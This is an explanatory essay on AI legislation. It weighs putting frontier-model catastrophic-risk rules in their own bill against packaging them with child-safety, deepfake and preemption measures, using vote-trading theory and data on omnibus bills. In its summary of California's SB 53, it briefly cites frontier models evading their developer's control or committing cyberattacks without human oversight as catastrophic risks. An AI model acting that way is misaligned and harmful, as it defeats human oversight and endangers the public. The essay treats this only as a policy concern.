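# Combining catastrophic-risk rules with other AI rules in one bill

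## What it means to put frontier rules and other AI rules in one bill

Artificial intelligence can do harm in several ways, and legislators must decide how many one law should cover. A chatbot may encourage a teenager to hurt himself. Software can copy a singer's voice or turn down a loan application for reasons nobody can explain. A separate worry is that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, might help someone build a weapon or carry out a crippling cyberattack, or might escape their developer's control. Catastrophic risk is the risk that such a model contributes to mass casualties or very large damage. A frontier provision is a legal rule aimed at that risk.

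Legislators can put frontier rules in their own bill or in a package, meaning a single bill that joins provisions on different subjects and goes to a vote as a whole. The other provisions might cover child safety, deepfakes, consumer protection or jobs. People who want frontier rules disagree about which approach gives those rules the better chance of becoming and remaining law. They disagree mostly about votes, bargaining and judges, and only a little about the technology.

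### What frontier provisions require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is a typical frontier law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, gives its definitions in full. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

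A large developer must write a framework for assessing and reducing these risks, publish it, follow it and review it every year. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. These duties don't give the state the power to stop a release.

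The common core of such laws is the published framework, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds in the California and New York laws, in bills from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and in international approaches. Some federal drafts are much stronger. One is the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released in March 2026. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), it would make developers give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, and would forbid deployment if they refused.

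### How other AI rules differ

Senator Blackburn's draft covers nearly every kind of AI rule, which makes it useful for comparison. The summary in her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how little the groups the draft would regulate overlap. The Algorithmic Accountability Act is a better model for consumer rules. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) describes it as a bill that would make companies using AI assess the AI's effects on consumers.

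| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | Who benefits | How the harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | The few developers of the largest models | The whole public, including people who never use AI | Mostly as a forecast |
| Child safety | Social media platforms and chatbot companies | Minors and their parents | Named children, bereaved families, lawsuits |
| Deepfakes | Distributors of unauthorised replicas, and platforms that knowingly host them | Performers, and anyone whose face or voice someone copies | A clip that anyone can play |
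| Consumer protection | Companies that use AI in decisions about people | Applicants and customers | Individual refusals, often hard to trace to software |
| Jobs | Employers and federal agencies, which must report AI-related layoffs | Workers | Layoffs whose cause people dispute |

The last column matters most in politics. When Representative Doug Fiefia presented Utah's H.B. 286, which requires both public safety plans and child protection plans, in January 2026, he opened with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide he blamed on a rushed release of ChatGPT. *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that the committee backed the bill unanimously. No frontier provision has a story like that behind it. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* cites polling in which 90% of Americans want Congress to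 put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the tech sector. That figure doesn't measure support for any particular bill.

The two kinds of rule also differ technically, because one applies to a product in use and the other to the model itself, which may be dangerous inside the company before any product exists. The child-safety part of H.B. 286 covers only chatbots with at least a million monthly users, and only behaviour that could lead to death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David*. Andrew Wood of the industry group TechNet told the Utah committee that combining child-safety and catastrophic-risk rules in one framework made several provisions unworkable, Cabrera reports. TechNet had its own reasons to oppose the bill, but the distinction it drew is real and matters when drafting the definitions.

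### How Congress passes a bill, or doesn't

A bill in Congress goes first to the committees that handle its subject, and most bills die there. Copyright, energy and technical standards belong to different committees, so a broad AI bill lets several chairs rewrite or stall it. The House and Senate must then agree on identical text. In June 2026 a House committee's version of the Kids Online Safety Act left out the "duty of care", an obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps against harm. *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (Axios, 2026) calls this duty a key feature of the Senate's approach.

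A bill usually faces its highest vote threshold in the Senate, where a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. Ending debate usually takes three-fifths of the chamber, or 60 senators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*. One party seldom holds 60 seats, so an AI bill normally needs votes from both. The President can still veto the bill, and Congress rarely overrides a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress typically accommodates the President's position earlier in the process.

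Most bills fail, but some pass because their failure would hurt legislators too much. The main must-pass bills are government funding bills and the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Don Wolfensberger, a former staff director of the House Rules Committee, called year-end spending bills "the last train to leave the station" in the Wilson Center's *Omnibus Spending Bills Portend Ominous Consequences*. Party leaders decide what to include in must-pass bills, and the final text often contains items that neither chamber had passed.

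Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, and Congress can preempt explicitly or by implication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* explains. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them. The Clean Water Act sets a floor, and ChangeLab Solutions points out that states have used the freedom it gives them. Congress can also make preemption temporary with a sunset clause, which Duke University (2022) lists among the less common devices. Preemption is something to bargain with because a ceiling replaces fifty possible rulebooks with one for AI companies, but may erase years of work by groups that have won state laws.

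### Four arrangements

A package puts several kinds of AI rule into one bill, as Blackburn's draft does. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* describes state bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that combine catastrophic-risk and child-safety rules. A horizontal law, such as the European Union's AI Act, goes furthest, covering AI across many uses and harms.

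A rider is a provision that legislators attach to a bill on another subject so that the two become law together. Legislators could attach a frontier rule to a bill this way. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill, but Congress later removed it. Child-safety groups and the AI safety group Encode had opposed the moratorium together, and Common Sense Media, the child-safety organisation leading them, complained that it had nothing to do with the budget.

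In vote trading, or logrolling, the measures stay in separate bills. A senator who mildly dislikes a frontier bill might vote for it, and its sponsors would vote for that senator's child-safety bill in return. Anton Leicht comes close to proposing this in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, where he suggests that sponsors of a frontier law could address other members' concerns through parallel bills on subjects like child safety.

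In the remaining arrangement, industry accepts federal duties in exchange for preemption of state laws. Those duties vary considerably. In June 2026 Blackburn and the White House discussed a deal whose federal rules, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, would include the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas, but no frontier rule. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft that surfaced in September would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care and give the federal government power to block unsafe models.

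A bill can fit more than one heading. The Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would put federal duties on frontier developers and preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That makes it an exchange, and its provisions for workers and students also make it a package, though Schonander and MacCarthy treat it as a model of the narrow frontier bill. Opponents may therefore object to the extra subjects or to the preemption. The legal institute LawAI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal frontier framework but wanted its preemption narrowed before it passed.

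### The argument for combining

The case for a combined bill rests on four premises.

1. Concern about other harms brings votes that frontier rules cannot win by themselves.
2. Those votes stay with the combined bill, although each added subject also gives someone a reason to oppose it.
3. The frontier text comes through the bargaining with its force intact.
4. The frontier provisions survive in court, even if judges strike down something else in the statute.

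The plan works only if all four conditions hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of holding and that they are independent. The chance that all four hold is then about 41%. That makes the plan a worse choice than a narrow bill with an even chance of passing and surviving, but a much better choice than a narrow bill with a one-in-ten chance.

Senator Blackburn has made the political case most openly. In April 2026, her office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026) collected endorsements from AI safety groups, including Encode and the AI Policy Network, and from the recording industry, film studios and bereaved parents. The Alliance for a Better Future called the draft the most complete proposal yet to "command the broad coalition a national standard requires". The AI Policy Network praised the collection of data on loss of control, and the recording industry praised the rules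 on training data and voice clones. Neither had to care about the other's clause, which is how a package is supposed to work. However, endorsements don't guarantee Senate votes. *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (Blackburn, 2026), which promotes the bill to the public, discusses children, creators, conservatives and communities but never mentions catastrophic risk. Perhaps the frontier clauses were meant to benefit from the stronger appeal of the others, but a sponsor who does not advertise a clause can also drop it with little political damage.

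In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan combine risk plans, incident reports and independent audits with measures for workers and students, arguing that AI will affect them all. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, told Transformer that he would ideally have federal transparency and auditing requirements for frontier companies, with risks to children addressed within that larger framework. He fears that separate laws for separate risks will pull companies in different directions, a concern that hardly depends on how many votes a bill can win.

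Advocates pay the least attention to the premise about courts. Child-safety and deepfake rules often regulate what people may say or see, which exposes them to free-speech lawsuits. If a court strikes down part of a statute, severability determines whether the rest stands. In many states, a combined bill could also violate the single-subject rule, a constitutional requirement that each bill deal with one subject.

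### The argument for separating

The first argument for a separate frontier bill is that a package attracts more opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation agreed with Blackburn that the government needs the capacity to evaluate frontier systems, and liked her plan to establish in statute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models. It still opposed her bill, largely over copyright, liability and the forced handover of model weights, and noted that a narrower bill would secure the Center "without the extra baggage". Leaving out the copyright title would remove that objection, but the objection to handing over weights would apply to any bill that required it. Loesel (2026), of the James Madison Institute, attacked the June exchange because he thought its child-safety and likeness rules would take away Americans' freedom to speak online.

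Schonander and MacCarthy want two laws, one on catastrophic risk from frontier models and one on consumer harms. They would leave energy and jobs to other bills. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, defends targeted catastrophic-risk bills and is puzzled that people who believe AI poses such risks keep opposing them.

Leicht worries that frontier rules could be lost in negotiations over a "Christmas tree" bill, which includes something for everybody. A well-funded opponent such as Leading the Future, a political spending group that opened with $100 million, might be unable to defeat a popular child-safety bill, but it could get individual clauses removed that few voters would miss. Leicht thinks the frontier clauses would go first, and he doubts that child-safety groups or unions would risk their own gains to save them.

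A narrow bill can have almost no opponents and still fall short of 60 votes because no senator's constituents are asking for it. Leicht proposes winning industry's support with preemption, but that would create different opponents. He concedes in *The Flood* that most of the alliance that fought the 2025 moratorium would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow AI safety rules.

Putting a measure in its own bill also keeps it out of disputes over other measures. During the fight over preemption in the defence bill (the NDAA), a writer in The Daily Signal urged Congress to take child safety out of both the NDAA and the preemption fight, because lobbyists were using the closed negotiations to water down the child-safety bills. The think tank ITIF wanted the same separation, but to help preemption pass. ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children’s Safety*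 (2026) asks Congress to pass preemption by itself and keep working on the other bills, which ITIF considers flawed.

But if the subjects are split into separate bills, the popular ones may pass first and use up the political pressure to act. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 covered child safety and data centres but not biological weapons or loss of control, according to Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*. Leicht had recognised this danger in *AI & Child Safety*, a week before he proposed his narrow deal. He wrote that companies have an incentive to offer quick fixes such as age checks and parental controls, because they expect the demand for regulation to fade once the most upsetting cases are out of the news.

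## When trading votes helps and when it fails

Arguments for and against a package both depend on predictions about how legislators will bargain. Economists and political scientists have studied such bargains since about 1960, mostly using roads and dams as examples, and later writers have been less hopeful about them than the early ones.

### Strong feelings and equal votes

A majority vote counts a passionate opponent of a measure the same as a lukewarm supporter. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) called this a serious defect in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. If the opponent could offer the supporter a vote on something else in exchange, both would be better off by their own standards. Trading changes the result only when the minority feels more strongly than the majority, since a majority that cares as much won't trade its votes away. Frontier rules could be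 such a case if a few legislators care about them a great deal and most have weak views.

Buchanan and Tullock imagined a township of 100 farmers. Each stretch of local road serves four or five of them, and everyone pays for repairs through a property tax. If the farmers vote on one road at a time, every repair fails, because about 95 of them would be paying for a road they don't use. If they trade votes, the roads get repaired. But a farmer needs only a bare majority, so he weighs the cost of the roads in his own bargain and ignores the cost to the 49 taxpayers outside it. With many overlapping bargains, the township ends up repairing every road to a costlier standard than the farmers along it would rationally choose. No coalition of 51 is stable, because the other 49 need to win over only two of its members.

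A package has the same effect as a vote trade, without any explicit promise. Because a single vote settles several issues, Casella and Macé (2020) call this implicit trading in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, a survey of the theory.

### Trades that leave everyone worse off

Buchanan and Tullock still thought trading would usually help. The best-known counterexample, from Riker and Brams's *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973), has three voters and six proposals. Each voter hates two of the proposals (−4 each), mildly likes two (+2 each) and likes the other two somewhat more (+3 each). Each proposal has two supporters, so without trading all six pass, and each voter comes out 2 points ahead.

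Two voters can therefore each give up a proposal they mildly like to defeat one they hate. The first trade defeats two proposals, raises both traders from 2 points to 4 and drops the third voter to −4. That voter then makes a similar trade with each of the others in turn. By the end, all six proposals have failed and everyone has 0 points, 2 fewer than if nobody had traded. Each trade helps the two voters who make it, but the third voter loses more than their combined gain. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for a legislature and that systematic trading can hurt all its members.

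Uslaner and Davis (1975), in a paper also called *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox survives even when decisions must be unanimous and nobody can be outvoted. The trades that would be best for the group aren't worth making for the individuals concerned, and the member who stays out of the trade benefits. But they expected legislators to learn from experience in some cases. They cite a House survey in which 68% of 22 new members and 81% of 21 longer-serving ones said they would trade votes with a colleague. One senior member added that trading seldom happened and was "more a matter of good will" than of specific trades.

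### A worked example with AI rules

Suppose a legislature has three equal blocs. Bloc A cares most about catastrophic risk, bloc B about children, and bloc C about freeing AI companies from state law. The table gives invented values for three measures and every combination of them. Each bloc votes for whatever leaves it better off.

| Bill | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C | Total | Against the status quo |
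|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier audits | +5 | −1 | −2 | +2 | Fails |
| Child-safety duties | −1 | +5 | −2 | +2 | Fails |
| Preemption of state AI laws | −6 | −0.5 | +5 | −1.5 | Fails |
| Audits and child safety | +4 | +4 | −4 | +4 | Passes |
| Audits and preemption | −1 | −1.5 | +3 | +0.5 | Fails |
| Child safety and preemption | −7 | +4.5 | +3 | +0.5 | Passes |
| All three | −2 | +3.5 | +1 | +2.5 | Passes |

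Each measure fails on its own, with two blocs against it and one in favor. Blocs A and B can pass audits and child safety together, and this package has the highest total in the table. So far Buchanan and Tullock are right. Two of three equal blocs would clear the Senate's 60-vote threshold by about six votes.

C then makes B a better offer. Child safety with preemption gives B 4.5 instead of 4, and C 3 instead of −4, so they drop A's package and pass their own. A ends up at −7, worse off than if nobody had proposed anything. But a motion to strike preemption would now win, because it would raise A from −7 to −1 and B from 4.5 to 5. That would leave child safety by itself, which loses to the status quo because A and C both dislike it, so the voting would end up back where it started.

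Majority preferences form a cycle whenever a majority passes a package of measures that would each fail alone. A majority would vote to strike each item in turn until nothing was left, yet a majority also prefers the whole package to nothing. In 1975 David Koehler published a proof that the conditions for vote trading are the same as those for cyclical majorities. Miller (1999), in *Logrolling*, says that many researchers found the connection independently in the early 1970s. For advocates of frontier AI rules, this means that someone could break up any package that depends on a trade by offering some of its supporters a better deal.

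The bill containing all three measures is a numerical example of Leicht's "Christmas tree" worry. It would pass, but B and C would both gain by removing the audits, with B going from 3.5 to 4.5 and C from 1 to 3. They have no reason to keep A's audit clause because they don't need A's votes.

A package can also pass while doing more harm than good. Suppose C loses 5 points from audits and 5 from child-safety duties, instead of 2 from each. A and B still gain 4 each and pass their package, but C loses 10 and the total falls to −2. The majority ignores C's losses just as the farmers ignored the other taxpayers. But these totals include only what the blocs care about. If legislators give too little weight to a small chance of catastrophe, a frontier rule could have a negative total and still be worth passing.

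### When the trading stops

If majorities can go in circles, it isn't obvious why bargaining ever ends. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, treat votes as physical ballots, each marked for one issue, which members can permanently give to each other. Members make a trade only if everyone involved would gain if the voting took place immediately afterwards. Casella and Palfrey prove that, from any starting point, some sequence of trades leads to a stable result, where no group can gain by trading again.

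The proof uses a total of all members' ballots, each weighted by how much its holder cares about the issue. In a basic trade, a member gives up a ballot on a minor issue for one on a major issue, so the total rises. The supply of ballots is fixed, so the total can't rise forever and trading has to stop. Larger or more complicated trades can lower the total, and some sequences of trades then repeat forever, but Casella and Palfrey show that there is always another sequence that ends.

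A stable result of vote trading isn't necessarily a good one. If only pairs of members may trade, they can get stuck in a result that all members would like to leave, as Riker and Brams showed. This can't happen if any group may trade, including the whole legislature. Trading can also lead away from an outcome that would have beaten every alternative in a straight majority vote, if there are more than three voters and more than two issues. Koehler's equivalence therefore fits the three AI blocs, where any two form a majority, better than it fits a real chamber in which small groups trade.

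Under the ballot rules, the AI example has two stable results. If A and B trade first, A holds two of the three ballots on audits and B holds two of the three on child safety. C can no longer lure B away, because B cannot cancel the audits. If B and C trade first, they secure child safety and preemption in the same way. Each party's values are the same in both cases, so the result depends only on which pair makes a binding deal first.

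Vote trades often don't benefit both traders. *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey 2017) reports an experiment in which 85 Columbia students, in committees of five, traded votes by computer on two or three issues with money at stake. Each student could see how much the others valued each issue. Trading ended at a stable allocation of votes in 76% of rounds with two issues and 64% of rounds with three. But only 17% to 26% of trades gave both traders an immediate gain, and over 40% made no difference to either trader's payoff. Students often gathered extra votes on the issues they cared about even when those votes changed nothing, perhaps as a precaution. Fewer than one trade in ten left both traders better off at the end of the round than when they made it.

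In every version of the experiment, the most common final outcome was the one that would have occurred without trading. The students negotiated for a few minutes in a laboratory, while professionals in Congress negotiate for months, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, the students had far better information than senators do. If each AI measure would fail on its own, the equivalent outcome is that none of them pass even after bargaining.

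### Why one bill is better than two promises

Members of Congress can trade only promises of votes, and *The Industrial Organization of Congress* (Weingast and Marshall, 1988) explains why those promises are weak. Suppose bloc A votes for a child-safety bill in June because bloc B has promised to support audits in September. By September, public opinion may have shifted, or amendments may have changed the audit bill. If B then backs out, A can't tell whether B's excuse is genuine, because only B's members know how much the vote would now hurt them with voters at home. A might also cheat by making the audits stricter once it has B's promise.

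A single bill avoids this because one vote decides both halves of the trade. Repeated dealings can also encourage people to keep their side of a trade, but only partly. Casella and Macé describe experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy in which people voted for one another's proposals in the hope of getting support in return, and earlier proposals passed more often than later ones. A frontier sponsor who has to trade across separate bills should therefore try to have the frontier bill voted on first.

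Putting everything in one bill protects the trade only if members can't remove individual items. Miller points out that legislators left out of a deal can propose striking one or two items, which helps everyone except the few who wanted those items. The trade holds best when leaders allow only one vote, on the whole text.

Legislators can also break a deal years after the vote. Weingast and Marshall imagine some legislators who want dams and others who want a regulatory agency. Once the dams exist, their supporters have nothing more to gain from the deal and can join a new majority to abolish the agency. Frontier audits are like the agency, because they are useful only while the government enforces them. In Weingast and Marshall's account, committees protect against this, since a committee that controls a subject can keep a repeal from reaching the floor. Frontier rules would therefore benefit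 from having supporters on the committee that oversees them, whichever bill they passed in. Deals within one committee are also safer than deals between two, since one committee can bring both halves to the floor as one bill. A broad AI bill loses some of that advantage because it needs several committees.

### Who chooses the package

Three packages in the table beat the status quo, so the result depends on who chooses which one gets a vote. Suppose one bloc's leader can write the bill and forbid amendments. A's leader would offer audits with child safety. B's and C's leaders would both offer child safety with preemption. Child safety passes in every case, but audits pass only if A's leader writes the bill.

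Casella and Macé note that a package's author can also add an item that every voter slightly dislikes, and the package will still pass if a majority likes the rest of it enough. No voluntary trade among the voters would have produced that item.

Câmara and Eguia (2017), in *Slicing and Bundling*, go further by letting a bill's author cut policies into parts. In their example, each of three voters gains 3 from one of three policies and loses 2 from each of the others. Every policy fails alone, and so does a bill containing all three. But the author can write three bills, one for each pair of policies, containing half of each policy in the pair. Each bill wins two votes, so all three policies pass in full and every voter ends up 1 point worse off. A limit of one bill would have prevented this. Câmara and Eguia prove that such a limit never hurts the voters if they all rank the policies in the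 same order. This is an argument for omnibus bills, though opponents of such bills rarely consider it.

Enacting only part of a policy can also rescue a bargain. For example, a preemption clause could last only a few years. Suppose, as Câmara and Eguia do, that enacting a fraction of a policy brings the same fraction of its costs and benefits. Then a bill with full audits, 70% of the child-safety duties and 70% of the preemption would give A 0.1, B 2.15 and C 0.1, so all three blocs could vote for it. B and C would still do better by leaving A out, so this bill reaches the floor only if its author wants or needs A's support.

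### Where the AI groups stand

Weingast and Marshall expect members of Congress to follow the organised interests in their districts, because these groups watch legislators closely and can mobilise voters. The groups active on AI fit the three blocs only roughly.

AI safety groups are the clearest match for bloc A. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Encode, the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that leaves states free to do more (ARI, 2026). The Great American AI Act would require audits of four leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), but one safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers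 of advanced AI.

We would expect parents' and child-safety groups to be bloc B, but Common Sense Media, the youth group Design It For Us and the Institute for Family Studies all signed the same letter. It describes stronger rules for children's chatbots as important but leaves them out of its minimum demands. If the letter is taken at face value, these groups want frontier audits for their own sake, so B's value for audits is above zero and A and B could pass audits without trading anything. But signing a letter is easy, and Leicht's doubt was about what such groups would do when their own bill was at stake.

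Their view of preemption matters even more. In the worked example, C can win B over from A only because B loses so little from preemption. If B lost more than 1 point instead of 0.5, B would do better with A and would turn C down. The letter urges Congress not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal standards, which suggests a larger loss. The White House had tried C's strategy in its June 2026 talks with Congress, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*.

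Creators don't belong to any of the three blocs. Senator Blackburn's draft and the White House offer both contained protections that creators want, but only the draft had frontier rules. Creators could therefore gain from a deal with either side, so a sponsor of frontier rules can't count on their support once someone else offers the same protections.

The position of unions is less clear. Tech Times lists them, along with consumer advocates, as part of a "revolt" against the Great American AI Act, even though that draft includes measures for workers. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that such measures don't win union support when the same bill freezes state laws.

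Developers are closest to bloc C, because they gain most from one national rulebook. How much a frontier rule would burden them probably depends on the rule. The September letter acknowledges that leading companies have already made voluntary transparency commitments, so a duty to publish information should burden them less than binding standards would. If TechNet's complaint about combined frameworks is sincere, a package also burdens the industry more than its two halves would separately.

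Legislators who defend states' rights dislike preemption, as A does, but may not share its interest in audits. State legislators such as Utah's Doug Fiefia also have their own bills that a federal ceiling could displace. Suppose a fourth bloc of equal size cares only about stopping preemption. B and C would then have only half the votes, so their deal would fail. The fourth bloc could protect A from its worst outcome, but it would have no reason to help A pass audits.

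### Where the assumptions break down

In the example, what a bloc gains from one measure doesn't depend on what else is in the bill. Economists call such preferences separable, and the argument that a majority can always strip a package item by item relies on them. Preemption breaks this assumption because losing state laws hurts bloc A much less if strong federal rules replace them. Suppose preemption costs A only 2 points when audits are in the bill, and 6 when they are not. The bill with all three measures then gives A 2 points, B 3.5 and C 1, so every bloc prefers it to the status quo. This is the best theoretical case for a grand bargain on AI. The bargain works only if the audits stay strong, and B and C would still prefer to remove them.

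The example also assumes that everyone knows how much everyone else cares, but real negotiators have reasons to hide this. B could pretend to hate preemption to get more from C, and A would have trouble finding out whether B was about to defect. B's choice of partner depends on a difference of half a point. No poll or letter of endorsement could measure a difference that small, so a frontier sponsor may not learn that a partner prefers another deal until the partner has taken it.

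Weingast and Marshall assumed in 1988 that parties don't constrain individual members, which is hard to defend now. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the Great American AI Act within hours of its release, even though one of the two members who wrote it, Lori Trahan, is a Democrat. Party leaders can make trades safer by punishing members who break promises, but they can also keep a bill off the floor when a bipartisan majority would pass it. In Casella and Palfrey's theory, limits on who may trade with whom don't prevent a stable result, but they can stop members from agreeing on a change that would help them all.

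## Whether bundled bills pass more often

In theory, combining two measures in one bill is safer for their supporters than promising to vote for each other's separate bills. Political scientists have counted how often measures become law as part of larger bills in Congress, and packages appear to do very well by that count. But the count doesn't show whether a given provision would be more likely to pass in a package than in its own bill, which is what a sponsor of frontier AI rules most needs to know.

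### How much law travels inside other bills

*Hitching a Ride* (Krutz 2001) found that over 98% of 242 omnibus bills from 1949–94 became law. People in Congress use "omnibus" loosely for their largest packages, so Krutz wrote a definition that others could apply. Krutz started from 1,180 major bills, identified mainly by how much space Congressional Quarterly, a publisher that reports on Congress, gave them. A major bill was omnibus if it covered at least three of 19 broad policy areas or at least ten narrower ones, and if its length exceeded the average by more than one standard deviation.

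Krutz then looked at the contents of the omnibus bills of 1979–94. Congress seriously considered 3,190 bills in those years, judging by Congressional Quarterly's annual almanac, and leaders attached 511 of them (16%) to omnibus bills. Of those 511, 98% became law, compared with 28% of the others.

Krutz found the attachments by reading summaries. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) used software to find matching text in different bills. They looked for "hitchhikers", whole bills that became law as part of another bill in the same two-year Congress. Over two decades, about half of the bills that became law were hitchhikers, they report in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. The sponsors of hitchhikers were more likely than other successful sponsors to belong to the minority party and less likely to be leaders.

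Krutz's 98% applies to bills that are already in a package, and the hard part for a sponsor is getting a bill into one. LegBranch estimates that a typical Congress introduces 10,000 bills and enacts about 300. If about as many bills become law inside other bills as pass alone, then only about 3% of introduced bills become law inside another one.

Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman, who lead a research group called the Center for Effective Lawmaking, published more recent figures in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (2024). For each Congress, they followed about 550 Senate bills that had advanced beyond committee and more than 700 bills that had passed the House.

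| What happened to the bills | 2017–18 | 2019–20 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bills: became law on their own | 24% | 21% | 29% |
| Senate bills: became law inside another bill | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| Senate bills: passed the Senate only | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Senate bills: died in the Senate | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| House-passed bills: became law on their own | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| House-passed bills: became law inside another bill | 7% | 8% | 12% |

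The number of Senate bills that became law inside other bills rose from 36 in 2017–18 to 102 in 2021–22. However, the total share of the Senate bills that became law, either alone or inside another bill, was 31% in both 2017–18 and 2019–20, so some bills may simply have changed routes. In 2021–22 more bills became law by each route, but one party controlled both chambers and the presidency, so the increase can't all be attributed to bundling.

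In this table, more bills pass alone than inside others. *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, by Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, found the opposite after a search of 30 years of laws for every bill that had gone into them. The results probably differ because the table misses the many bills that enter a package without ever leaving committee. Volden and Wiseman's *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (2025) reports that Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska introduced 59 bills in 2023–24. None became law alone, but Congress put much of the text of 11 of them into other laws. *Highlights* counts hundreds of such bills in that Congress but gives no percentage to compare with the earlier ones.

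The annual defence bill was the most common vehicle for passing other bills in 2023–24, and members have also attached AI provisions to it. Senator John Cornyn of Texas got much of the text of 12 bills into other laws, and nearly all of those bills concerned the armed forces or national security. Only one of the seven bills he passed separately was about defence. This suggests that provisions are easiest to add to a must-pass bill when they are close to its subject, so a frontier AI rule about weapons or cyberattacks would be easier to add to the defence bill than one about general audits.

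### What the success rates leave out

The success rates of 98% for attached bills and 28% for the rest don't show how many laws bundling added, because leaders choose what to attach and may choose bills that would have passed anyway. Krutz's figures imply that about 1,250 of the 3,190 bills became law, about 500 of them in packages. If all 500 would have passed alone and leaders bundled them only to save time, bundling added no laws. If none of them would have passed alone, bundling raised the share of bills that became law from 24% to 39%. If the attached bills were exactly as promising as the rest, it added about 360 laws.

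Selection can also make packages look worse than they are. Hanson (2014), in *The Senate majority party manipulates the way that budgets are brought*, studied the annual spending bills of 1975–2012, 39% of which ended up in omnibus packages. Senate leaders were more likely to give up on passing the bills separately when their majority was small, divided or far from the minority in its views, so they bundled when passing anything was hard. Debating a package also cut the number of recorded votes on amendments to 29% of the usual level, which makes it harder for opponents to remove parts of a deal one by one.

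Failed packages rarely enter the data. Krutz could count one only if it had received heavy coverage, and studies of enacted laws exclude them. If leaders abandon a package before introducing it, there is no bill to count. Researchers can see packages in the House before the final vote, and there bundling looks less effective. Bills that the Rules Committee combined before a floor vote in 2011–16 drew more party-line votes than other bills and were no more likely to become law.

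A bill can also count as a success after losing its most important clause. Casas and colleagues counted only whole bills, but the Center for Effective Lawmaking gives credit when a large portion of a bill's text becomes law. *Just How Unorthodox?* (Reynolds and Hanson 2023), a study of omnibus spending laws, included a bill if the law contained all or part of its text. It generally checked a bill by hand if at least 20% of the bill's words matched the law. A frontier bill that kept its definitions and reporting duties but lost its audit requirements could count under either of the last two methods.

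Research on riders covers failures better because it follows provisions that Congress dropped as well as those it kept. *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders* (Hassell and Kernell, 2016) traces hundreds of riders on spending bills from 1985 to 2008, some of which drew veto threats from the president. A threat made the Senate 15% more likely to remove a rider, according to LSE's *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills* (2016). It also made the Senate 19% more likely to deadlock and leave the bill for an omnibus package. Threats had little or no effect in the House. Presidents presumably threaten vetoes over the riders they dislike most, which might have met resistance anyway. Still, if the White House opposes a rider on frontier AI, the trouble is likely to come in the Senate.

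### Contested bills, and who contests them

Krutz found that leaders often attached difficult bills. If they attached only easy ones, bundling would do little for frontier rules. Krutz used a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a bill changes its chance of inclusion when the other features stay the same. The published estimates are for a bill with a 50% chance of inclusion, where the effects are largest. The last column below applies them to a bill that starts at 16%, the average rate.

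| Feature of the bill | Chance if it was 50% | Chance if it was 16% |
|---|---|---|
| The president opposes it | 89% | 61% |
| Its subject is spread over unusually many committees | 86% | 54% |
| It faces opposition in Congress | 80% | 43% |
| It is unusually prominent | 6% | 1% |
| It is unusually prominent and faces opposition in Congress | 20% | 5% |

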